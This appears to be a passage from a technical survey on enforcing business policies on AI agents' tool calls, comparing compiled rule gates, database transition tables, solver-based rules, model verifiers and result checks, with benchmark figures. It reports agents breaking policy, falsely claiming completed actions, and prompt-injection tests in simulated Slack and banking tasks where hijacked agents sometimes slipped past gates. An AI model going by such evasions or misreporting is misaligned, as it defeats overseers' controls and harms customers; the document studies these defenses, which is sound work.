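| The rule covered every tool and NOMOS couldn't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five runs (42 for the airline and 45 for retail), so the airline's drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules makes the model's drafts look worse than they were.

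To measure the effect of the checks, Yu and colleagues switched them off for a separate set of drafts. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 rules in the airline gate and 3 of the 5 in the retail gate could never work properly. A larger hosted model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication at the airline desk, which has no tool for it, and would have blocked every call.

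The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. One might forbid opening an order before the identity check, while another forbids the identity check before opening the order. The checks also can't verify that a rule matches the meaning of its clause. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the compiled rule blocked both.

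A rule can also fail by never blocking anything. In a simulated Slack workspace, where hidden text tried to hijack the agent, NOMOS attached a rule about the `recipient` argument to tools that have no such argument. The rule did nothing, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through those tools. An extra check that applied the rule to the right arguments stopped all 15, but it also blocked much more legitimate work than before.

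### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled gates on *τ²-Bench* with gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, as the agent. They ran 250 airline and 456 retail conversations with the gate and the same number without it. They then counted violations among the calls that actually changed data:

| Desk | Gate | Changes executed | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
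| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The airline percentages have very different denominators: 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. The 116 leaves out the 226 calls the gate refused, because those never executed. Including them gives 342 attempted changes, close to the 353 without the gate, so the model was apparently no more careful than before, and the gate stopped most of its attempted changes. Counting violations per conversation avoids this problem and still shows a large drop, from 0.94 to 0.01 for the airline and from 0.41 to 0.09 for retail.

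The scoring used a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so the gate wasn't scored against its own rules. But a change that broke a clause outside the scoring rules still counted as clean. In an audit, a stronger model compared a sample of changes with the full policy. Of 100 changes that the scoring rules had passed, it flagged 14 under clauses those rules don't cover, though the true number is uncertain because its judgements on other clauses were often wrong. The gates NOMOS compiled also lacked rules for two retail clauses, which accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations.

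The scoring also required a new "yes" for every change, even if the customer had already agreed to several at once. If one "yes" can cover a list of announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and those with it become 2.6% and 5.3%. The gate still prevents most violations on this reading, but the rates without it are much less alarming.

Blocking so many calls didn't clearly change how many tasks the agent completed. The success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline agent and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for the retail agent, but neither change was statistically significant. The airline agent did become more consistent, with significant gains in the share of tasks it passed on two, three or four attempts.

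### Replaying old conversations

Some rules pass every structural check and are still wrong. In a trial run on the telecom policy, NOMOS compiled the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. For each rule and tool, the software counts how many calls the gate would have refused in conversations that ended successfully. A sensible rule should refuse few of them. This one would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. NOMOS therefore flags individual pairings of a rule with a tool, so a person can remove the bad pairing and keep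 the good one.

The replay takes almost no extra computation, since the conversations already exist and the gate needs no model. But this is the only defect it has caught so far, and the researchers set the threshold for a flag, 90% of calls refused, with this case in mind. It flagged nothing on the airline and retail desks, not even the rule that blocked basic economy upgrades. Success at a task also doesn't prove that every call was legal. When the gate would have refused a call, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a live agent would try something else.

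A company that processes refunds could check last year's status changes against its transition table before turning on the trigger that enforces it. If the table would refuse 300 refunds that clerks moved straight from requested to approved, either the table is missing a move or the clerks were skipping verification, and a manager would have to determine which. The check is much less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because it flags only changes the table would refuse.

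### A compiled gate against a model that checks every call

Instead of writing exact rules, a company can have a second language model read the conversation and judge each proposed change. That also lets it consider clauses that no fixed rule can decide. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier of this kind, which works from a checklist made from the policy. Yu and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with three sets of fixed rules over the 250 airline conversations:

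| What checked the calls | Preparation | Model calls for checking | Success, k = 1 | Success, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rules compiled by a small local model | 40 model calls, no fee | 0 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| 14 rules compiled by a larger hosted model | 40 model calls, $1.02 | 0 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| 16 hand-written rules | Not timed | 0 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Model-based verifier | A checklist | 347 | 47.2% | 38.0% |

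The average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the compiled gate. The gate itself takes about 3 microseconds per decision. The differences in success between the verifier and the gate could be due to chance, but success at k = 5 fell to 16.0% when a small local model did the verifying. A company that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider would therefore do better with the gate.

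The preparation column understates the work NOMOS requires, because somebody has to build the vocabulary before it can compile anything. The vocabulary has 34 conditions across the three desks, and each needs code that evaluates it and entries in two tables. A refund desk that wanted to add a condition such as "the parcel was insured" would have to program it first. Yu and colleagues don't report how long building the vocabulary took, but it may well be most of the work.

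### Datalog and solvers

Other researchers translate the policy into a logical language. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A refund rule might be:

```
Deny(a) :- SetsStatus(a, r, "paid"), not Approved(r).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", so the software denies action a if the action would mark refund r as paid and nothing establishes that r is approved. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a refund counts as unapproved unless its approval can be derived.

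A language model can draft these rules from the policy. People or software then check that every requirement has at least one rule (coverage) and that the policy justifies every rule (faithfulness). A rule can seem to pass both checks and still be too loose. For example, the airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a change, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even if it was for a different booking.

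The airline and retail policies each became several dozen rules. Across three large models from several companies, the rules raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. Yu and colleagues cite a gain from 58% to 98% for the same system, measured on only six selected tasks. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how long it took to write or check the rules.

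In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used Z3, the same solver as Agent-C, and described their failed attempts at writing the rules. When a model translated the 1,242-word airline policy directly, the code was full of errors. When the model could see the errors and try again, it produced 50 to 60 lines that ran but left out many of the rules. A commercial AWS tool then produced about 600 lines, which a model judged to cover roughly 95% of the policy.

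Those 600 lines still allowed forbidden cancellations. One clause permits a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the tool had translated it as:

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

The solver looks for any way to make all the statements true together. If the customer booked 30 hours ago, the left side is false, and the statement holds whether or not cancellation is allowed. The solver can therefore assume that it is, and the call goes through. Leaving out the policy's other grounds for cancelling, the rule should have been:

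booked within 24 hours ↔ cancellation allowed

A person reading the policy assumes the second meaning without noticing. Datalog would probably have avoided this mistake, because it treats "cancellation allowed" as false unless a rule establishes it. Winston and colleagues found such gaps by running the benchmark and fixed them by hand.

In the final test, 29% of the agent's attempted changes were invalid with the solver, compared with about half without it. The agent also made fewer correct changes with the solver, and overall success barely changed. A language model supplied the facts for each check by reading the conversation, so even a perfect rule could be applied to a wrong booking time.

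### State machines that a model drafts

In *Turnslide*, Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues (2026) had a model draft the state machine in two calls. The first call finds the states from a description of the task, the list of tools and a few examples. The second writes the guards and transitions for each tool. For a car, the state machine might track whether the doors are locked, the brake is pressed and the engine is running, and allow the engine to start only if the first two are true.

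Training small models on practice conversations generated from the state machines raised their accuracy by about 10 points compared with practice data made without any plan for the order of the tools. A simpler plan, based on which tools usually follow each other, raised accuracy by about 8 points, and the difference between the two plans is within the margin of error.

Nobody checked the drafted state machines, and Fainman and colleagues warn that errors in them could carry over into the data. Such errors are tolerable in training, where a wrong transition spoils some of the examples, but a transition missing from a database trigger would block every customer who needed it. The same two calls could give a refund company a useful first draft, but a person would have to check all 30 pairs before the company enforced it.

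### Testing the rules

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based check on tool calls, recommends tests that exercise every rule, scenarios written by someone other than the rule's author, and mutation tests. In a mutation test, the tester breaks a rule and checks that at least one test fails. If someone changes "up to $500" to "below $500" and every test still passes, no test covers a refund of exactly $500.

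A status table is unusually easy to test because it is finite. A short program can attempt all 30 moves on a copy of the database and confirm that 8 succeed and 22 fail. Whoever writes the expected results should take them from the policy, because a test based on the table would only compare the table with itself.

Longer policies have too many cases for that, so several systems generate the tests or proofs automatically. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compile policy documents into guard code for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, the compiler rewrites each guard until it passes tests based on model-generated examples. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a formal specification, a check that implements it, and a machine-checked proof that the two agree. In both systems, a model that misreads the policy can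 produce a wrong rule and a test or proof that supports it.

Comparing two descriptions can expose some of these errors. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds benchmarks for agents, uses one formal description of how the tools behave and another of the compliance checks. A solver then searches for a sequence of tool calls on which the two descriptions conflict. A person still has to decide which description is right, but a concrete sequence, such as one that assigns a warehouse picker before anyone has checked the stock, is much easier to judge than a page of logic.

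### Rules that pile up

Once agents are in use, people add rules after each failure and seldom remove any. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tracks the written instructions for coding agents in one project over 41 days. The text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in the first 18 days. A length limit shortened the main file, but the rules moved into other files. A manual edit then cut the total by 32%, but it grew by 27% by the end of the study.

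These were instructions for a model to read, so the study isn't direct evidence about enforced rules. Enforced rules could pile up in the same way, and an outdated one does more harm than an outdated instruction because the agent can't ignore it. But enforced rules are easier to review, because the log records which rules have blocked calls and a manager can check whether those blocks still make sense.

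Keeping copies of a rule in several places can also cause errors. The refund company might have its transitions in a database table, the gate's Python code, a workflow diagram and the agent's instructions. If the company updates only three of the four, the agent may keep attempting a move that the trigger rejects. The gate could read the transitions from the database table, and a program could use the same table to write the transitions in the agent's instructions.

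### Refunds already under way

A rule change also affects cases that started under the old rules. Suppose a manager approves refund R-1042 on Monday, and on Tuesday the company introduces a fraud check between verification and approval. The company adds a status called "screened" and removes the direct move from verified to approved. Screened refunds may become approved, denied or cancelled, so the table now has 11 permitted moves.

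R-1042 is already at "approved", and the rules still allow it to move from approved to paid. The agent can therefore pay it without a fraud check, and the trigger raises no error. The proof that no refund can skip a step depends on every refund having followed the same table from the start, which R-1042 has not done.

Workflow researchers have studied this problem, known as dynamic change, since the 1990s. One common test, called compliance, is whether the new process could have produced the case's history so far. If a refund has passed through the statuses s₀, s₁, …, sₖ and T′ is the new set of permitted moves, the refund complies if

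(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) is in T′ for every i from 1 to k

A refund passes the test if it has so far gone from requested to verified, so it can continue under the new rules and will get its fraud check. R-1042 fails because T′ no longer contains the move from verified to approved. The company needs a log of past statuses to run this test, since the status column holds only the latest one.

If a refund such as R-1042 fails, the company could cancel it and ask the customer to claim again, which is safe but annoying. It could also move the refund back to "verified", but the trigger forbids that move. A programmer would have to make the change under a login that can bypass the trigger, and the manager would then have to approve the refund again.

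Or the company can let R-1042 finish under the old rules. For this, each refund and each permitted move needs a version number, and the trigger's lookup becomes:

```sql
SELECT 1 FROM refund_transitions t
WHERE t.rules_version = OLD.rules_version
  AND t.old_status = OLD.status
  AND t.new_status = NEW.status
```

New refunds get version 2, while R-1042 keeps version 1. The agent's login can update only the status column, so the agent can't switch a refund to the easier rules. Keeping open refunds on their original version is the least disruptive choice, and it suits a change made for convenience. If the company added the fraud check because somebody was stealing from it, every open refund should go through the check, even if some customers have to wait.

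Removing a status can leave refunds stuck. If the company dropped "verified" and deleted its entries from the table, a refund at that status would have no permitted move left, and the trigger would reject every attempt to change its status. With version numbers, the company keeps the old entries until the last refund that needs them has closed. That could take months if a refund is waiting for a manager, and the company has to test and maintain both sets of rules until then.

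## Which instruction violations the rules catch and miss

An agent at the refund company could break its instructions undetected even if the company had a transition table in its database, a gate in front of its tools and a log of every conversation. Whether software can catch a violation depends mostly on where the evidence is. It may be in the record's status, in another field of the record, in the log of earlier calls, or nowhere a program can look.

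### Four kinds of violation

| Violation | Refund case | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden transition | The agent moves R-1042 from requested to paid | The transition table, in a trigger, gate, workflow engine or typestate |
| Failed guard | The agent moves a $620 refund from verified to approved without a manager's login | A guard that takes the amount from the record and the role from the login |
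| Missing step | The agent marks a refund as verified without opening the receipt | A monitor that reads the log of calls, or a receipt tool that alone can set the status |
| Wrong reason, record or facts | The agent approves a claim because it believes a false story, or cancels R-1043 when the customer meant R-1042 | Usually no fixed rule, though a person or a second model may notice |

Forbidden transitions are the easiest violations to catch because both statuses are in the database and there are only 30 pairs of statuses to check. Guards catch violations almost as reliably if their inputs are reliable.

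To catch missing steps, the rules need a log that ties the earlier step to the right record, as the identity monitor does with its set of customers. The broad rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, such as requiring an approval before any payment, could let an approval for R-1041 clear a payment for R-1042.

He and colleagues also write rules about where a value came from. In their airline rules, the amount in a refund call must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. At the refund desk, a rule like this would stop an agent from refunding $620 on a $260 order just because the customer mentioned that figure.

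### Why a wrong reason is hard to detect

Suppose a customer has two approved refunds and asks the agent to cancel R-1043, but the agent cancels R-1042. The rules allow a refund to move from approved to cancelled, and the command is the same one the agent would send if the customer had asked to cancel R-1042.

Kang, Yu and Hwang prove a general version of this point in *PolicyGuard*. Let A be the proposed call and H everything that happened before it, and let p be the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. A check that receives only A has to give the same answer whatever H was. If it scores each call between 0 and 1, its mean squared error is at least

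E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring the history. If half of all identical cancellation calls follow a customer's "yes" and half don't, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. That is the error from answering "50%" every time, and further analysis of the call can't reduce it.

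The same reasoning applies to checks that use more information. An honest customer whose parcel arrived empty and a liar with the same story can produce the same record and conversation. Neither a second model reading that conversation nor a human clerk could tell the two customers apart without new evidence, such as the courier's record of the parcel's weight.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives some idea of how common this is. It describes JevAct, a gate that combines code checks on tool results with a small model's answers to yes/no questions about the conversation. Of 260 labelled airline calls, 101 were incorrect. Of those, 42 passed every question compiled from the policy, because the questions cover the airline's rules and not the customer's request. Whether all 42 count as instruction violations depends on the instructions. An agent told to do only what the customer asks violates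 that instruction if it books the wrong flight, but a transition table contains no rule against it.

A hijacked agent can also stay within the rules. Yu and colleagues tested their compiled gate on simulated banking tasks containing hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. The gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent sent the injected payment to somebody the account holder had paid before, which the policy allows.

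### Violations by omission

If the agent leaves R-1042 at "verified" and never returns to it, a trigger or gate receives no call that it could reject. Schneider described this limit on blocking.

The simplest remedy is a clock. If the refunds table also stores the time of the last status change, a scheduled job can look for neglected cases:

```sql
SELECT id, status FROM refunds
WHERE status IN ('requested', 'verified', 'approved')
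  AND status_changed_at < now() - interval '5 days';
```

The job can then pass them to a person. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that works through software tickets and has a similar mechanism in its state machine. A timeout puts the work into a failure state, and a "stalled" state lets the next scheduled run retry it or a person take over. Inaction thus becomes a recorded state that other rules can act on, although the timeout doesn't show whether the delay was neglect or had a good reason.

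Some duties arise only when the agent takes another action. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built an engine that works out such duties for an in-car assistant. One rule requires the assistant to close every window that is open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the engine returns the missing calls to close the first two windows, with their arguments filled in. The engine simulates the proposal before working out which calls are missing, so if the assistant also planned to open all four windows to 50%, it would return calls to close all four.

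Another check in the same system compares the assistant's reply with its actions and rejects "I have closed all windows" if no call closed them. A refund desk could use the same check to catch an agent that says it has sent money when it hasn't.

On 30 hidden test tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the system solved 80.0% at least once in three attempts, against 66.7% for the baseline. It solved 53.3% in all three attempts, against 50.0%, a difference of one task. It did worst on ambiguous requests, where code could check that the assistant had asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. The checks also raised token use to 362,000 per attempt, from 82,000 for the baseline.

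Agents can also give up too early. Before an agent hands a telecom customer to a human, JevAct uses a small model to judge which repairs on a checklist the conversation has settled. If a required repair is still open, the agent gets one chance to reconsider. JevAct raised the share of telecom tasks solved in all three attempts for all eight agents, including the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, which rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend heavily on how the simulated customer behaves. In a replay of 609 handoffs, the check flagged 319 of the 533 repairs that the tasks still needed, but also 193 of the 245 that they didn't need.

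He and colleagues look for omissions before the agent calls any tools. The agent writes a plan in the form of a state machine, and a program verifier tests whether every path through it obeys the rules, including rules about required later steps. In one example, a plan to cancel a booking checks when the customer booked but not whether any of the flights have already departed, so the verifier rejects it. The agent can still deviate from a verified plan or stop halfway through it.

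### Four questions behind a catch rate

A company that claims its rules catch 90% of violations could mean several things. It helps to ask four questions separately:

- Can a program decide the rule from the data available?
- Did somebody encode the rule correctly?
- Does every write pass through the check?
- Are the data that the check uses true?

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose agents make 200 attempts in a year that break company policy:

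| Condition | Share that meets it | Attempts remaining | Attempts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can decide the rule | 65% | 130 | 70 |
| Somebody encoded it correctly | 90% | 117 | 13 |
| The write passes through the check | 95% | 111 | 6 |

200 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 111

The rules catch about 56% of all violations. The company could also accurately report 86% if it counted only violations that a program could decide, or 95% if it counted only violations of rules it had encoded correctly. All three figures depend on the data being true. If one in ten of the 111 checks used false data and let the call through, the number caught would fall to 100.

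With perfect encoding and complete coverage, the rules would catch only 19 more violations. Catching the other 70 would require judgement or information the company doesn't have.

Each share is a percentage of attempts, not rules, so a company could encode 90% of its rules and still miss most violations if agents mainly break the other 10%. More than half of the violations that got past Yu and colleagues' retail gate broke one of two clauses that their compiler never encoded.

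Published results often answer only some of these questions. He et al. report 100% conformance for four models, against at most 93% for competing methods. Like Agent-C's 100%, their 100% measures conformance only to the rules the researchers encoded, in a test where every tool call went through the monitor.

The hardest condition to verify is whether a fact is true. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer has agreed. But the gate would still accept a customer's lie or an outdated record.

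### How much of one policy a program can decide

Kang and colleagues split the airline policy of *τ²-Bench* by hand into 43 requirements and labelled each with the information needed to check it. They found that 14 can be checked from the arguments of the proposed call alone, while the other 29 (67%) also require the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup.

The 67% understates what rules can do, because a gate can usually perform the lookup itself. Separating the 29 by label gives a clearer picture:

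| Information needed | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | 14 | A booking has at most five passengers |
| A lookup | 10 | Nobody may change the flights on a basic economy booking |
| The conversation | 15 | The customer must say "yes" before a change |
| Both a lookup and the conversation | 4 | Insurance must cover the reason for cancelling |

A gate with access to the database could therefore check about 24 of the 43 requirements, or 56%. It could also check parts of the mixed requirements. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. The first three conditions can be checked in the records. If none of them holds and the customer has no insurance, the gate can reject the cancellation without knowing the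 reason.

Even some of the 15 conversation requirements are easy for software to check. The policy allows only one tool call per turn, and a program can count the calls. It can also look for a customer's "yes", as Concordat's keyword test does, though such a test misclassifies some replies. Other requirements, such as not making subjective recommendations, need judgement.

Some of the labels are debatable. The argument-only group includes the ban on changing a trip's origin or destination, but checking for a change would seem to require the existing booking. It also includes the ban on compensation "for any other reason", which surely requires knowing the reason. Kang and colleagues identify three other borderline cases, and reclassifying those would lower the count from 29 to 26. "Roughly half" is a safer summary than 56%.

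Rules that cover half of a policy won't necessarily catch half of the violations, because a single requirement about the conversation can account for a large share of them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rule requiring the customer's confirmation produced 61% of the gate's 226 blocks in airline and 84% of 208 in retail. These figures come from one fairly small model and a strict reading of the rule that requires a new "yes" for every change.

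### A second model for rules that need judgement

The main alternative for such rules is a second model that reads the conversation, like the *PolicyGuard* verifier that Yu and colleagues compared with their gate. It lets lookups through unchecked. For each proposed change to the data, it marks every requirement on a checklist as met or not met, then allows the change or blocks it with a short explanation of what to do next.

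Kang and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and verifier. They compared it with the guard code of Zwerdling and colleagues, which can't read the conversation. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent passed in all four attempts:

| Agent | No check | Guard code | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
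| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With the verifier, the three agents together passed 15 more tasks, including 13 in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. All three agents passed all 24 of these refusal tasks in every attempt when the verifier was in place. On retail and telecom, the researchers tested only GPT 5.4, which passed one more task out of 114 in each.

The verifier needed access to the conversation. Without it, a simpler version blocked every change, and the agent's success on tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero. Using a separate verifier may also have helped. GPT 5.4 reached 58% with one, but only 50% when it reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist.

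A verifier can't provide a guarantee, however. It once accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and another time a false claim that a particular flight existed. The airline's tools rejected both calls. In another test, the researchers hid a note in the tool results saying that an administrator had approved everything. Changes went through in 2 of 96 runs with the verifier and 11 of 96 without it, although the note didn't directly cause the changes in either of the 2 runs with the verifier. The verifier also blocked a valid change because the customer had answered "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of just "yes".

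Models are particularly unreliable on facts that code can check. When Yu and colleagues compared a stronger model's verdicts with those of hand-written rules, the two disagreed on 77 calls. According to the transcript, the model's verdicts were factually wrong in 30 of them. For example, it classed bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour limit. The rules were wrong in only 3, and most of the rest depended on how one reads the policy.

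The encoding problem also remains. A model wrote *PolicyGuard*'s checklist, and an audit found that the checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, 8 partly and 1 not at all. The verifier could still consult the original policy, which a compiled gate could not do.

The two methods therefore work best together, with code checking the records and a model reading the conversation. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, JevAct's code checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%, the model's questions alone raised it to 57%, and both together raised it to 72%. Success stayed at 50% when every change was sent back once without being checked. One run can't establish the exact size of each effect, but most of the gain seems to have come from the code checks. JevAct isn't a hard limit, though, because after rejecting two proposals it lets the next one through unchecked.

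### Approved actions with unapproved results

A call can satisfy every rule and still leave the wrong data behind. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to change an invoice from pending to paid. After approval, the company may blocklist the vendor before the agent acts. A database trigger may send an unapproved notification along with the update. Or the payment service may accept the payment but its reply may get lost, causing a retry that pays the vendor twice.

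Their system, EffectMatch, checks the result as well as the request:

1. Before the call runs, the company's application lists the changes it approves. The agent has no part in this.
2. The software ties the approval to the current state of the data and to one execution, so nobody can reuse it later.
3. The call runs in a database transaction that stays open, and the software records every change, including those made by triggers.
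4. If the recorded changes match the approved ones exactly, the software commits them. Otherwise it rolls everything back.
5. It saves the decision, and later steps may start only if the saved decision is a success.

Comparing the agent's changes with the approved changes could catch some errors that a transition table permits. If the customer clicks a button to cancel R-1043 and the agent cancels R-1042, the changes don't match the approval. The software also rejects a result that leaves out a required change. But if a manager approves a refund because of a false story, the check misses the problem because the agent's payment matches the approval.

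EffectMatch was tested on 206 shopping, support and travel tasks, each run three times with deliberately introduced errors. When a required write was removed, ordinary execution saved the wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, while the final data were still correct in the others. Undoing the work whenever a tool reported an error reduced the number of wrong results to 138, and EffectMatch reduced it to zero. EffectMatch also saved all 618 correct results.

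The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the software compared each result with a saved copy of the correct one. In a smaller, more realistic test with 12 tasks, the researchers worked out the approved changes in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules, and EffectMatch again rejected all 117 wrong results. The main difficulty is writing those approvals. This is easy for "pay R-1042 and change nothing else", but a request to rearrange a family's flights might require working out the whole answer before the agent begins.

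EffectMatch added about a millisecond to a typical task in a local simulator. It can't undo a payment that an outside service has already made, so it can only record the mismatch or uncertainty and stop the next step.

### Whether better models make the limits unnecessary

Better models break fewer rules, and in some tests there is already nothing for the rules to catch. *Beyond Approved Actions* reports 108 runs of three agent set-ups, one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, on six tasks without added errors. Every run produced the correct data. If models keep improving, a company may spend more on writing and maintaining rules than the remaining violations would cost it. Better models also make fewer errors that no rule can catch, such as cancelling the wrong refund.

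However, the evidence for very low error rates is weak. Even if all 108 runs were independent, a true error rate of 2.7% would produce a perfect record about one time in 20. At that rate, a desk that handles 100,000 refunds a year would make 2,700 errors. The runs repeated six easy tasks, so they give even weaker assurance than 108 independent runs would.

A model's average violation rate also depends on who the customers are. In Sikaroudi's test, a model that never broke the confirmation rule with polite customers often broke it with impatient ones. People who want money they aren't owed will look for wording that works, and can then reuse it. A trigger rejects the move from requested to paid regardless of the wording.

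Even a tiny error rate adds up. If an agent makes a forbidden payment with probability p on each refund, and the refunds are independent, the chance of at least one in n refunds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent one in 100,000 chance of breaking a rule on each refund, the chance of at least one violation in 100,000 refunds is 63%. If the rule is correctly encoded as a state transition that every write must pass through, that chance is zero, whatever the agent's error rate. This guarantee also holds after a change of model, when the error rate would have to be measured again.

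Some failures come from missing information, which a more capable model can't make up for. EffectMatch uses 38 pairs of tasks that look identical before execution, one harmless and one with a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide in advance which tasks to allow, so it could only allow or stop both tasks in a pair. It allowed 8 pairs and stopped 30, letting through 8 hidden side effects and holding up 30 harmless tasks. A check after execution but before the commit classified all 76 tasks correctly. Likewise, an agent with perfect judgement could still try to pay R-1042 a moment after a manager had cancelled it, and the database would have to block the payment.

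The guarantee can fail if people encode a rule wrongly or leave a second tool unguarded. They couldn't test every conversation an agent might have, but they can test all 30 status moves before any customer is affected. Once they correct a rule, it stays corrected until somebody changes it.

A guarantee is therefore most worthwhile when a short rule can prevent an expensive or irreversible mistake, such as paying an unapproved refund. A few lines of SQL that prevent such a mistake are worth keeping even if the agent would almost never make it without them. For a minor rule that takes days to encode, a model that rarely breaks it may well be enough. No rule can guarantee the right decision on claims that depend on credibility, so the company has to rely on a better model, better evidence or a person.

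## False blocks, exceptions and lost flexibility

A rule that stops every forbidden payment can also stop a payment that company policy allows. After such a false block, the customer waits for money the company owes them, and the agent can do little to help. As models improve and break fewer rules, false blocks will make up a growing share of a gate's rejections, even if the gate gets no worse.

### Why precision falls when violations are rare

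Suppose agents make 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 break a rule. A gate that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the 9,900 legitimate calls makes 95 correct blocks and 198 false ones. It handles 98% of all calls correctly, but its precision is 95 / (95 + 198), or 32%, so about two out of three blocks are mistakes.

In general, if p is the share of calls that break a rule, c the share of violations the gate catches and f the share of legitimate calls it blocks, then

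precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The same gate performs very differently as p changes:

| Violations in 10,000 calls | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |

A company that switched to an agent with a tenth as many violations would move down one row. Its customers would face about as many false blocks, but the gate would prevent far fewer violations. To reach 90% precision with 100 violations, the gate could wrongly block only about one in 940 legitimate calls.

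Checks that rely on a language model often block many legitimate calls. The guards tested in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) rejected roughly 6% to 9% of compliant requests. If 100 of 10,000 calls were violations, a 6% rate would mean that only about 14% of blocked calls were violations. In *AgentTrust* (2026), adding a model's review to fixed rules cut the share of missed violations on one benchmark from 5.4% to 0.8%, but raised the share of harmless actions flagged from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the same 10,000 calls, the added review would catch about 5 more violations and block about 660 more legitimate calls.

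A fixed transition table causes no false blocks if it matches the policy and reads current data, however rare violations are. But an error in the table blocks the same kind of request every time. The 198 false blocks might therefore come from two or three bad rules, and correcting one could remove dozens of them. In the audit by Reddy and colleagues, one baggage gate similarly produced most of the false blocks.

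### Four causes of false blocks

| Cause | Example at the refund desk | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is wrong | The table leaves out the move from approved to cancelled | Every such cancellation fails |
| The rule is too broad | A limit meant for cash refunds also covers store credit | One group of requests fails |
| The data are out of date | The gate reads last night's copy of the database | The same call succeeds the next day |
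| Nobody foresaw the case | A bank returns a payment after the refund is marked "paid" | A rare request fails every time |

Wrong rules are the easiest to find because they tend to block nearly everything they apply to, like the telecom rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. A correct rule can also become wrong later, as happens in hospitals with software that interrupts doctors with warnings. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic and incorrect medical content among the causes of malfunctioning alerts, along with failures to update alerts when policy or workflow changed.

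Dropping a single word can make a rule too broad. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to translate written instructions into enforceable rules. One instruction restricted bulk calendar changes. The model's version left out "bulk", so the software flagged an agent that had moved one appointment.

Repairing a rule can also broaden it. After Yu and colleagues repaired a rule in the simulated Slack workspace, it blocked any message whose target the user hadn't named, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to read something to find the target.

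Out-of-date data can cause a false block even when the rule is right. A check can also be too sensitive to new data. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of harmless changes.

Unforeseen cases are the hardest to fix, because the exception may look exactly like what the rule was meant to stop. Yu and colleagues' banking rule allows payments only to people whom the account holder has named or who already appear in the account's history. In one task, the account holder asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, but the payee's account number appears only in that file, so the gate blocks the payment. Allowing account numbers from files would solve this, but an attacker can put an account number in a file too.

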